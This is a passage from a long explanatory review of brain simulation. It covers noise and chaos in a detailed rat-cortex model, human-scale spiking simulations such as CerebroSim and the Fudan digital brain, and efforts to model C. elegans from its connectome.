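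Synaptic noise determined how fast the runs diverged. When release failures were the only random events, the runs diverged about as fast as with every noise source on. With only the random channels or only the random current, they diverged much more slowly, although the final difference was nearly the same. Synaptic noise dominated even in the 1,137 irregular neurons. Nolte and colleagues then turned up the artificial current to see how strong another source would have to be to matter. With synaptic noise on, the current made no difference until it was strong enough to move the voltages by about 1 mV on its own, roughly half as much as synaptic noise does.

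### Reliable spikes in response to input

The team next stimulated the block with spikes that other researchers had recorded from 30 neurons in the thalamus of anaesthetised rats while the animals' whiskers moved. The spikes entered the block along 310 input fibres. Every run received exactly the same spikes, but the synapses that passed them on were as unreliable as the others.

Some neurons now fired at almost the same moments in run after run. The team compared spike times across 30 runs, blurring each spike with a bell curve 5 ms wide. Identical spike times score 1 on this measure, two spikes 2 ms apart score 0.96, and two spikes 10 ms apart score 0.37. A small group of the 2,024 pyramidal neurons examined came close to 1. But the average voltage correlation between runs across the whole block ranged only from about 0.1 to 0.4. The paper's claim of "millisecond precision" therefore applies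 to some neurons at some moments, and most of the block remained quite variable.

The network remained chaotic during the stimulus. When the team saved its state partway through the stimulus and restarted it with new random seeds, the two runs lost the similarity that came from their shared state about as fast as they had without a stimulus. Without a stimulus, the correlation between two restarted runs falls from 1 to the low level of unrelated runs. During the stimulus, it also falls to the level of unrelated runs, but that level is higher because every run receives the same input, which keeps pushing certain neurons to fire at certain moments.

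Fibres from the thalamus make up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, 4% in layer 5 and less than 3% in layer 6. To test whether these fibres simply force the neurons to fire, the team gave each neuron its normal thalamic input together with spikes recorded from the rest of the block while there was no stimulus. Only the neurons close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable. So the connections that amplify noise when the block is left alone are also needed to spread a reliable response through it. The team could not say exactly how, but they found that input spikes were most effective when they arrived within a few milliseconds of each other, and that neurons with many incoming connections were more reliable. This suggests that many inputs carrying the same signal can make up for the failures of individual synapses.

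Reliability also depended on the calcium level, rising sharply as it approached 1.25 mM, where the model best matches living cortex. Above that level the neurons remained reliable, but the whole network fell into all-or-nothing bursts and responded in much the same way to different stimuli. A brain that behaved like this would be easier to predict but would function poorly.

### Recordings from living cells and animals

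Experiments on real neurons support several parts of this account, though none tests all of it. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. With a steady current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at nearly the same time in every trial, but small variations added up, and the timing of the last spike varied by about 31 ms. With a current that fluctuated as natural input does, neurons could repeat nearly all their spikes to within 1 ms. A steady current brings the voltage to the threshold slowly, so a little noise can shift the spike's timing a lot, whereas a sudden rise in current pushes the voltage past the threshold at a definite moment.

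Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the synapses with drugs, so their experiment shows that the mechanism that produces spikes is precise, but not how much noise the synapses add. That precision agrees with the simulation, in which channel noise mattered little. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004) reports that in living visual cortex, a neuron's voltage varied much less between repetitions of a stimulus than its firing did. Carandini attributed the difference to the firing threshold.

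The best-known evidence for the network's sensitivity to small disturbances comes from a 2010 paper by London, Roth and colleagues, *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that processes whisker touch and found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. Each of those spikes can affect further cells. They concluded that the exact timing of single spikes is too unreliable to carry much information, so cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire, an arrangement called rate coding.

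More recent work suggests that an added spike can also carry information. In a preprint, *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used patterned light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice, usually adding between one and seven spikes. About 15% of the neighbours they recorded fired more within 132 ms, compared with the roughly 2.5% their test would pick out by chance. The responses varied greatly from trial to trial, but a program given only the activity of the other neurons could identify with about 60% accuracy which of up to ten cells had been stimulated. Only 54 of the 193 targeted neurons responded well enough to include, so the result may not be typical of all cells. Still, it weakens the inference that single spikes are lost in the noise because the network amplifies small disturbances.

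Strong input can make cortex respond consistently in behaving animals. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that had learned to feel objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable because, for example, a neuron that averages half a spike per touch must fire on some touches and not on others. From the simulation, we would expect something like this when the input is sudden and well controlled.

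Spike counts in living cortex often vary much more than in the model. But when Nolte and colleagues varied the model's input from run to run instead of repeating it, its counts varied about as much as those in living rats. Much of the apparent noise in an animal's spike counts could therefore be a reliable response to signals that the experimenter cannot see. In EPFL's *Brain finds order amidst chaos*, Markram went further and said that fluctuating activity in a live animal "is reflecting order, not noise and chaos". The simulations support this for spike counts, but they support the opposite for the exact timing of spikes when there is no stimulus.

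The 2019 paper showed that one detailed model can produce both reliable and unreliable spike timing. It claims to have resolved the debate about whether precise spike times can matter in cortex, but it did not show which kind of timing real brains use, as its authors acknowledge. A later study of living cortex, *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, still describes the question as open.

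### Limits of the simulated block

The model covers only a tiny block of young rat cortex, without most of its normal input. The missing input is a serious gap because the simulation's main result is that input can make the network much more reliable. The simulation doesn't show how reliable the block would be if it were connected to the rest of the brain, and no experiment has directly confirmed that real cortex overcomes chaos the way the model does.

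Some of the details missing from the model would add noise and others would reduce it. Ion channels opening and closing at random in long, thin axons could shift spikes by several milliseconds, while real synapses may hold more than one vesicle and so fail less often. When the team added vesicles, the runs diverged more slowly, but synaptic noise still dominated with the two or three vesicles per synapse that best fit the measurements. Other missing parts, such as neuromodulation, glia and direct electrical connections between neurons, would affect how fast the runs diverged only if they moved voltages by about 1 mV or more.

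*Untangling emergent cortical dynamics*, Nolte's doctoral thesis, describes the approach as "zero tweak", meaning that the team did not adjust the model to produce particular patterns of activity. This makes the results more credible than those of a model built to be chaotic. But the team still chose the calcium level, which strongly affects how reliable the spikes are. That choice matters less for the finding of chaos, because the voltages diverged quickly at every calcium level the team compared.

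The block also has no task to perform, so the experiment can't show whether two runs with different spikes would lead to different thoughts or actions. The divergence times limit how far ahead one can predict voltages and spikes, but they may be of little use for estimating how far ahead one can predict behaviour.

### Is the noise useful?

The traditional view is that noise is interference and the brain reduces its effect by averaging across neurons. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their errors are independent, their average has a tenth of the error of a single neuron. London and colleagues' results fit this view, and so does the simulation without a stimulus, in which synaptic noise severely limited how precisely any neuron could repeat its spikes. However, averaging requires many cells to carry one signal, and it works badly when neurons make the same errors together.

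Irregular firing alone does not show that a network contains this kind of noise. In the model in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow deterministic rules, but their spikes look almost perfectly random, even while the network holds a memory and receives no noisy input.

Others argue that the brain uses its randomness. In *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models*, Habenschuss, Jonke and Maass (2013) worked out mathematically how it could do so through sampling. A noisy network moves through many patterns of activity, and they proved that under fairly general conditions it spends a fixed share of its time in each pattern, whatever state it starts from. If the network's connections give likely interpretations of the input a larger share, the network represents probabilities. Another part of the brain could then estimate how likely an interpretation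 is by counting how often the corresponding neurons fire.

The same wandering can help a network search for solutions. Habenschuss and colleagues built a network for Sudoku in which the connections between neurons encode the rules of the puzzle. The network moves at random among possible solutions but spends most of its time in those that break few rules or none. Without noise, such a network could get stuck on a wrong answer.

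This theorem also suggests that the simulated block's short memory doesn't rule out every kind of prediction. A network that soon forgets its starting state is hopeless to predict spike by spike, but the share of time it spends in each pattern may be quite predictable. However, the proof assumes that the connections stay fixed over the period in question, and it does not show that real connections produce useful probabilities. The paper's evidence about brains includes the finding that perception switches at random between two readings of an ambiguous picture, as it would if the brain were sampling, though a brain could also switch for other reasons.

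Feng and Du (2026), in *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*, take the idea much further. They claim that the brain is intelligent because of its noise, chaos and irregular parts, and that digital machines lose creativity by eliminating them. In their most specific proposal, connections change slightly at random, a chemical signal broadcast through the brain indicates whether things went better or worse, and the changes that coincided with success are strengthened. This is a workable way to learn, and it does need variation, but a seeded generator can supply that, so the proposal does not show that a digital copy of a brain would lack anything. They support their broader claims, such as that intelligence is proportional to diversity, with a wide survey of other people's findings but no experiment that tests them.

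Some researchers argue that chaos is useful to the cortex. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their mice with a simulated network of 90,000 units and found the best match near a critical point, where activity neither dies out nor takes over the network. At that point, a single neuron's spikes reached the most other cells, and a program could best identify where the spikes had started. On this account, the sensitivity that makes cortex hard to predict also helps it detect unexpected events.

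A brain would still have to keep such sensitivity under control. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani, 2026) studied this with only three equations, for excitation, inhibition and background drive. The equations are chaotic on their own, but when the researchers let excitation drive inhibition and pulled the background drive back towards a normal level, the chaos gave way to a regular cycle and the variation fell by 93%. They chose the equations because they were simple and chaotic, and did not derive them from real neurons, so the result shows how feedback could suppress chaos but gives little evidence of how chaotic cortex is.

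So far, the evidence that noise disturbs spike timing is more direct than the evidence that the brain benefits from noise. The sampling theory explains how noise could help, but nobody can yet test it properly by making an animal's synapses reliable and seeing whether the animal gets worse at guessing, searching or learning. A modeller could compare runs with random and deterministic synapses in a simulation that performs such tasks.

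## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

To simulate a whole brain instead of a small block of cortex, modellers have had to give up most of the detail of the Blue Brain models. In September 2026 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China took this approach further than anyone before. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) described the team's simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, without the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the computing in many other supercomputers (Morgan, 2026, *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*).

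### How the team built the model

The team began with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides a picture of the brain into small blocks called voxels. They assumed that the number of neurons in a voxel is proportional to its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. On that basis, they assigned about 16 billion neurons to 18,432 voxels of cortex and 70 billion to 1,536 voxels in the rest of the brain. The average cortical voxel has about 870,000 neurons, and the scan contains no information about individual neurons.

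The team based the wiring between voxels on diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that measures how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres. They divided the strength of each connection from a voxel by the voxel's total and treated the results as probabilities. For example, if a voxel had strengths of 6, 3 and 1 to three others, 60%, 30% and 10% of its long-distance connections would go to them. The team used the scans to set roughly how many connections run between two voxels, and chose the neurons they join at random.

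Each voxel contains a small circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. The program draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a normal distribution. Each neuron also receives random background spikes that represent activity the model leaves out. Feng and colleagues kept the synapses fixed because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set plasticity parameters across a whole brain. That decision is reasonable, but it means the network cannot learn through its synapses.

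CerebroSim's synapses are fixed, which makes it less random in one respect than Blue Brain's block of rat cortex, where most of the noise came from synapses that failed at random. The chance events during a CerebroSim run come from the background input. The network may well be chaotic, but the team did not report a test for this, such as adding one spike to one of two otherwise identical runs and checking whether they diverge.

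### What the simulation produced

The biological results consist of two plots of spikes from 5,638 of the simulated neurons, about one in 15 million. These neurons come from four voxels in a part of the cortex that processes touch. In the "normal" version of the network they fire steadily, and in the "epilepsy" version the excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters. Feng and colleagues interpret the difference as a breakdown in coordination between excitation and inhibition, but they do not explain what they changed to produce the epileptic version. They also compare neither plot with recordings from people, so the plots do not show that either version resembles a patient's brain.

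Comparing the model with a living human brain would be difficult in any case. Researchers usually observe activity across the whole brain with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, while spikes last about a millisecond. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals, and they hope that better models of how neurons affect blood flow will reduce it. Some of the mismatch may come from the current blood-flow models, but it could also come from the simulated wiring or neurons. The team can't tell which, because it has no recordings of individual spikes across a human brain.

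They also do not state how much brain time they simulated. The main computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, or about 49 minutes. If it covered one second of brain activity, the simulation ran about 2,900 times slower than a brain, and if it covered ten seconds, about 290 times slower. Most of the paper's measurements are of computing performance. For example, when the team increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the model in proportion, the program kept 91% of its efficiency. This is an impressive engineering result, but it does not depend on the network resembling a brain.

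### Scheduling and seeds

Feng and colleagues relied on determinism to make the program fast. Each node runs many threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time. When spikes arrive, the threads add them to the inputs of the receiving neurons, and two threads may try to update the same neuron at once. Suppose the neuron's stored input is 10 and each thread must add 1. If both read the 10 before either writes its result, both write 11, and one of the spikes is lost. Whether this happens depends on tiny differences in timing, so the program could give different results from run to run.

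Programmers often prevent such accidents with locks, but these slow the program by making one thread wait for another. The CerebroSim team instead assigned each receiving neuron to one thread in advance. Each thread reads all the spikes that have arrived but handles only the synapses onto its own neurons, so two threads never write to the same neuron. This removes one cause of unrepeatable runs, but the whole simulation may still not be repeatable, because the order in which spikes arrive from other nodes may affect the rounding. The team did not report running the full model twice and comparing the results.

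The program also uses the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. This delay averages about 76 time steps in the model, so the computer can send a spike early and hold it at its destination until the right step. The speed of the computer's network then doesn't affect when the model neuron receives the spike. Sending spikes early and bundling small messages into larger ones made the program 59% to 262% faster than a version that used standard communication routines.

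Memory is the other problem. For each synapse, a program has to know at least which neuron it leads to, how strong it is and how long its delay is. If each of these numbers takes 4 bytes, a synapse needs 12 bytes, and the whole model needs

100 × 10¹² × 12 bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1.2 petabytes. Spread over 18,432 nodes, this comes to about 65 gigabytes each. A LineShine node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 64 gigabytes of much faster memory, so the synapses would fit, though not quite in the fast part, where the team found that they work best.

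Feng and colleagues found a way to avoid storing the synapses. Their program draws the connections from a pseudo-random generator and never changes them, so it can regenerate them when needed. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed from the neuron's number, a global seed and a few other values. The generator uses this seed to produce the same targets, strengths and delays each time, and the program can discard them after delivering the spike.

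The team measured the savings on 144 nodes, in a simulation of about 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65.0% of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%. The team does not state whether the full-size run regenerated its synapses or stored them. The machine had enough memory to store them, so the calculation above does not show which method was used.

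Regeneration works only for synapses that came from a generator and have not changed since. If a synapse grew stronger with experience, the program would have to store its new strength. No one could recover the wiring of a real person's brain from a seed, because no generator produced it. The method saves so much memory because the model's wiring contains very little information. Tables derived from the scans, a few rules and one seed are enough to rebuild all 100 trillion synapses exactly.

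Seeds can also reduce communication between processors. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) built networks in which a neuron on one processor often connects to neurons on another. Both processors need the same list of connected neurons. The program gives their random number generators the same seed, so each processor can produce the list itself instead of receiving it from the other. Unlike CerebroSim's regeneration method, this program then stores every synapse individually.

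### The Fudan, Jülich and Fugaku simulations

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) reports a network with 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 GPUs. The researchers based the network on scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, a co-author of the paper. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second, because the computer had more spikes to deliver.

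Lu and colleagues tested the arithmetic more thoroughly than the CerebroSim team did. They inserted a small test network into the large one, ran the same test network on ordinary processors, and found that the spike times agreed to the millisecond. They also compared time steps of 1 ms and 0.001 ms. After one second of brain time the voltages differed by about 5%, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. Lu's team considered this error acceptable because they were comparing the model with fMRI measurements only 0.8 seconds apart.

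Their best-known result is a correlation of 0.93 between the model's fMRI signals and those of the resting brain, averaged over all voxels. The team obtained it by repeatedly adjusting the strength of the synapses in each voxel to follow the recorded signal, so it measures how well they could fit the model and is little evidence of whether the model can predict anything new. They also did the fitting on a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then transferred the settings to larger versions. If a network with 430 times fewer neurons can reproduce the signals, reproducing them with the full model doesn't show that the other 85.8 billion neurons matter.

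The team's visual experiment was a harder test. One author lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant he found each of 30 pictures. The model has no eyes, so the team estimated the input to its visual cortex from the activity recorded in his visual cortex, then let the signal spread through the rest of the network. The correlation between simulated and real brain activity was 0.98 in the visual region, where the team had fitted the model to the recording, and 0.53 on average across the brain. The team then trained a simple statistical model to predict ratings from the real brain's activity and applied it to the simulated activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his own.

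The result is real, but the information about the pictures came from the author's visual cortex, and the link between brain activity and ratings came from his answers. The digital brain did not look at the pictures or form opinions about them. To learn what the simulated neurons contributed, the team would need to compare these predictions with ones made directly from the recorded visual signal.

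Golosio and colleagues, who work partly at the Jülich research centre, estimate that their program could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the centre's supercomputer, JUPITER. That is roughly the size of the human cortex. The largest network in their paper had 230 million neurons, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had demonstrated a cortex-sized network running on JUPITER. The 230-million-neuron network ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules prevented a larger run. To study bigger networks, the team had four processors each build only its own share of the network, and measured the memory this took. No neurons fired in these tests. The team extrapolated the JUPITER figure from this work.

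Researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a smaller brain with more detailed neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, they used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions. Feng and colleagues give its size as 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes. That is about 62 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim. The machines differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much more computing power detailed neurons need, but it shows why nobody has simulated a human brain with them.

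| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Speed against real time | What was validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point neurons | MRI and diffusion imaging, completed at random | not stated | computing efficiency; no match to brain recordings |
| Fudan digital brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neurons | scans of one person, completed at random | 65 to 119 times slower | spike times against a second computer; fMRI fit with 200 million neurons |
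| Jülich network | 230 million run; 20 billion estimated for JUPITER | 2.59 trillion run; 100 trillion estimated | point neurons | random | about 15 times slower for a separate macaque model of 4 million neurons | spike statistics of the macaque model against earlier code |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | about 9 million | 26 billion | biophysically detailed neurons | Allen Institute data on cells and connections | — | computing efficiency on up to about 150,000 nodes |

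### The cost of running a large brain

Better software has made large simulations much faster. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* describes a network of 0.52 billion neurons that took 28.5 minutes to simulate one second of brain time on JUQUEEN, an older Jülich supercomputer. New data structures reduced this to 5.2 minutes on the same machine. Smaller models also still need a lot of computing time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of simpler ways to model the brain, reports that a model of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons needs about 200 core-hours to simulate 10 seconds of activity. That would take about 16 minutes on the 768-core machine used.

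Adding processing power alone would not help much. CerebroSim performed 24.44 million billion calculations a second, only about 1% of its nodes' theoretical maximum. Simulating a point neuron takes little arithmetic, but the computer has to fetch data from scattered places in memory and send huge numbers of tiny messages. Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for mammalian simulations in general, and name memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits.

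More realistic wiring would increase these demands. In the Fudan model, neurons average at most about 1,000 synapses in any brain region, while neurons in a human brain can have 10,000. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware, or some 126,000 GPUs for their largest run.

Speed matters most for learning, which takes an animal or a person days or years. At the Fudan model's best speed, one year of experience would take 65 years to compute. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) says that modellers would like to run networks 100 times faster than real time, especially when the connections can change. At that speed, a year would take less than four days to compute, but the simulation would have to run 6,500 times faster than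 the Fudan model did.

### Why size is not evidence of cognition

Suppose someone randomly shuffled the synapses in a living person's brain but preserved the number of neurons, the number of synapses and the strength of the links between regions. The person's memories, language and skills would presumably be gone, because they depend on which particular neurons connect. CerebroSim and the Fudan model resemble this shuffled brain, except that nobody ever knew the original wiring. Most of their neurons are in the cerebellum, as in a real brain, and the Fudan team gave those neurons an average of only 100 synapses each.

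Realistic firing is weak evidence too. Golosio and colleagues' largest network has one group of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, connected at random. Its neurons fire about 8 times a second, a plausible rate for cortex, even though the network represents no particular brain region and performs no task.

The dispute over IBM's 2009 "cat-scale" simulation, which Markram called a hoax, was about the same point. The name referred only to the size of the network, and Markram was right that such a comparison can mislead people. But more detailed neurons would not have been enough to produce a cat's mind, since his own 2015 model had them and could not perform any task.

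The builders of large networks have a good reply to part of this criticism. Markus Diesmann, who leads the work on JUPITER, has argued that large networks behave differently from small ones, according to Futurism. One reason is easy to calculate. If each neuron receives K inputs from a network of N neurons chosen at random, two neurons share on average

K²/N

of them, because each of the first neuron's K inputs has a chance of K/N of also reaching the second. In Golosio and colleagues' network, K is 11,250. With 112,500 neurons, two cells would share about 1,125 inputs, a tenth of the total, and would tend to rise and fall together for that reason alone. With 230 million neurons they share about 0.5. A modeller who shrinks the network must therefore accept too much shared input or remove most of the synapses, and either choice can change how the network behaves.

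This is a good reason to build large networks, but it does not show that a large enough network will think. Thomas Nowotny, who helped develop the technique of regenerating synapses on GPUs, objected that a brain-sized simulation is not a simulation of the brain. He and Diesmann can both be right, since Diesmann is talking about activity that appears only at large scale and Nowotny about whether the model matches a real brain.

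Nowotny's objection also explains why faster computers will not solve the problem by themselves. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who proposes judging a model by how much biological measurement constrains it. The Fudan model does poorly by this standard despite its size. It divides the brain into 23,863 voxels, and only 0.72% of the possible pairs have a measured connection, so about 4 million numbers describe all the wiring between voxels. The model has more than 11 million synapses for each of these numbers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion imaging also cannot show the direction in which signals travel, which a copy of a brain would need to include.

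## The worm whose wiring has been known since 1986

The largest simulations use randomly wired networks. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best place to check how much a real wiring map would help, because biologists have had a map of its nervous system for forty years. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. It crawls forwards and backwards, follows chemical gradients to food, and learns to avoid chemicals it has encountered alongside something harmful. The simulated versions do much less, and Schons compares today's brain models to a disappointing zoo where "even the worm can't really crawl".

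### What the map contains and what it omits

John White and his colleagues took 15 years to produce the map. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens, on printed electron microscope images. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the map they published in 1986 contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. The images came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map describes a typical worm rather than a particular one. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals. Mostly the same neurons touch each other in every worm, but up to half of the synaptic connections can differ, even between worms of the same age and sex.

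Like other connectomes, the map doesn't show what a signal does at each synapse, so modellers have to infer it. They need to know each synapse's strength, which a team that redrew the map in 2019 estimated from the number of tissue slices the synapse spanned. That number measures the synapse's size, which is only a rough guide to its effect. Modellers also need to know each synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. The sign depends on chemicals and receptors that the images do not show.

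The map also omits the cells' electrical properties. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage probably rises and falls gradually rather than in spikes. Experimenters have measured how the voltage responds to input in only a few of these neurons.

Some signals bypass the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that a neuron can release into the surrounding fluid and that act on any cell with a matching receptor. Researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor, and none of these routes appears in a wiring diagram. Neuromodulation and learning also strengthen some connections and weaken others, so the same wiring can work as several circuits.

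### Two neurons with the same wiring

A network of two neurons is enough to show why the missing numbers matter. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through a synapse whose strength we know to be 1. Each neuron multiplies its total input by a gain, a number that stands for the cell's electrical properties and does not appear on the map. If A receives an outside input I, and B receives an outside input J, their activities are

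a = g_A × I,  b = g_B × (a + J)

An experimenter stimulates only A, records only B, and finds that B's activity is always six times the input. The two gains must therefore multiply to 6, but they could be 2 and 3, or 3 and 2, or any other pair with that product. More recordings of the same kind would never settle the matter. The two models disagree only when B receives some input of its own:

| Input to A | Input to B | B's activity if the gains are 2 and 3 | B's activity if the gains are 3 and 2 |
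|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The experimenter could decide between the two models by stimulating B directly. Recording A would also work, since an input of 1 gives A an activity of 2 in one model and 3 in the other. Neither model involves chance or chaos, yet anyone who picks the wrong one will mispredict the response to new stimuli. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, both models simulate the recorded behaviour, but at most one emulates the two cells.

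Unknown synapse strengths cause a similar problem. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* describes a case in which two input neurons drive a third, which responds to one stimulus and stays silent for another. Silence shows only that the input did not exceed the threshold, so a range of strengths fits the recordings. However, one of the two synapses is present in every solution, so researchers can infer some of the wiring even from ambiguous recordings.

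*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies the problem in large artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands for a real nervous system with a known connectome. A second network, the student, has the same connections but different values for the unknown properties of its neurons, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The paper reports that the connectome often does not determine the activity, even for networks that perform a specific task, but that recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity. The two-neuron example suggests why, since anyone who records A also learns the gain of B.

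This is encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a brain too large to record in full. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) add some support in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, where they found that such predictions are more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. But the student in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's study starts with a complete and correct list of the teacher's connections. Someone modelling a worm starts with a list that leaves out the influence neurons have on each other through peptides and is not quite correct for the individual animal.

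### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its behaviour. Its contributors combined the wiring diagram with models of neurons and muscles, and with a simulated body that moves through fluid. They had recordings for only a small share of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated the rest from related channels in other species.

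According to the 2025 survey, OpenWorm's simulated worm could move in basic ways, but following chemicals, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still goals. In the version the survey describes, signals run from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm cannot react to what it encounters. Contributors were working on adding sensory feedback. Many of the project's products, including its models of cells and of the body, have been useful to others.

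Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, admire OpenWorm's treatment of the body and the physics of swimming but object to its treatment of the neurons. They argue that it is "essentially impossible" to infer from behaviour, or even from recordings of ongoing activity, how neurons affect each other, because many different combinations of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour. This is the same as the two-neuron problem, but with hundreds of cells and thousands of unknown numbers.

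In 2024, Chinese researchers introduced BAAIWorm, which reuses parts of OpenWorm and adds the feedback OpenWorm lacked. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes the concentration it senses next. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45%, below the 90% threshold for a "whole-brain" simulation. It divides each neuron into segments shorter than two micrometres and uses 14 types of ion channel.

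The team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells, then derived parameters for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program chose the properties of the synapses so that the activity of pairs of simulated neurons would rise and fall together about as much as it did in calcium recordings. The team let the program make a synapse excitatory or inhibitory even where its known transmitter suggested the opposite. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

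With these settings the simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards the chemical, the only behaviour the survey reports. When the team removed the synapses or gap junctions, the network's activity changed and the worm moved forward less well. This shows that the model's behaviour depends on its wiring, but the fitted synapses may still differ from the real ones, because a model fitted only to correlations can get the causes wrong. A better test would be to stimulate single neurons in the model and compare the results with those from a living worm.

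Some researchers train artificial neural networks on recordings alone, without modelling the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and predicted each worm's activity from its recent past. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The team's figures imply that extending them to two minutes would take about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks would still not model the senses or behaviour.

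### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head by switching on single neurons with light and recording how the others responded. This required worms in which every neuron reacts to one colour of light and glows when active, without the recording light setting the neurons off. Sharma, Randi and colleagues (2024) describe the strain they bred in *TWISP*. Making the light-sensitive proteins too early can stunt or kill a worm, so the animals start producing them in quantity only when given a drug later in development.

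The team held 113 awake worms still for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they shone light on one neuron, usually picked at random, for a third to half a second. Coloured labels let them recognise the same neuron in different worms and combine the results. They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and tested 23,433 pairs, 66% of those possible, counting A to B and B to A separately. They tested some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

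In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call these pairs functionally connected. Many of the other pairs are undecided, because the responses were too unreliable to count as a connection but not absent enough to rule one out.

A signal may reach its destination through several other neurons, so the team could not compare their results with the map directly. They built a simulation from the map's connections, signs estimated from gene activity, and common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the same neurons in the simulation and compared its responses with the measured ones.

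The map was of some use. Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. The simulation's overall R², which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was below 0, meaning that its predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response.

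One possible reason is that the team had guessed the signs and strengths wrongly. For instance, a neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but excites it with a peptide instead. So the team had a program choose the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. The agreement improved but remained poor.

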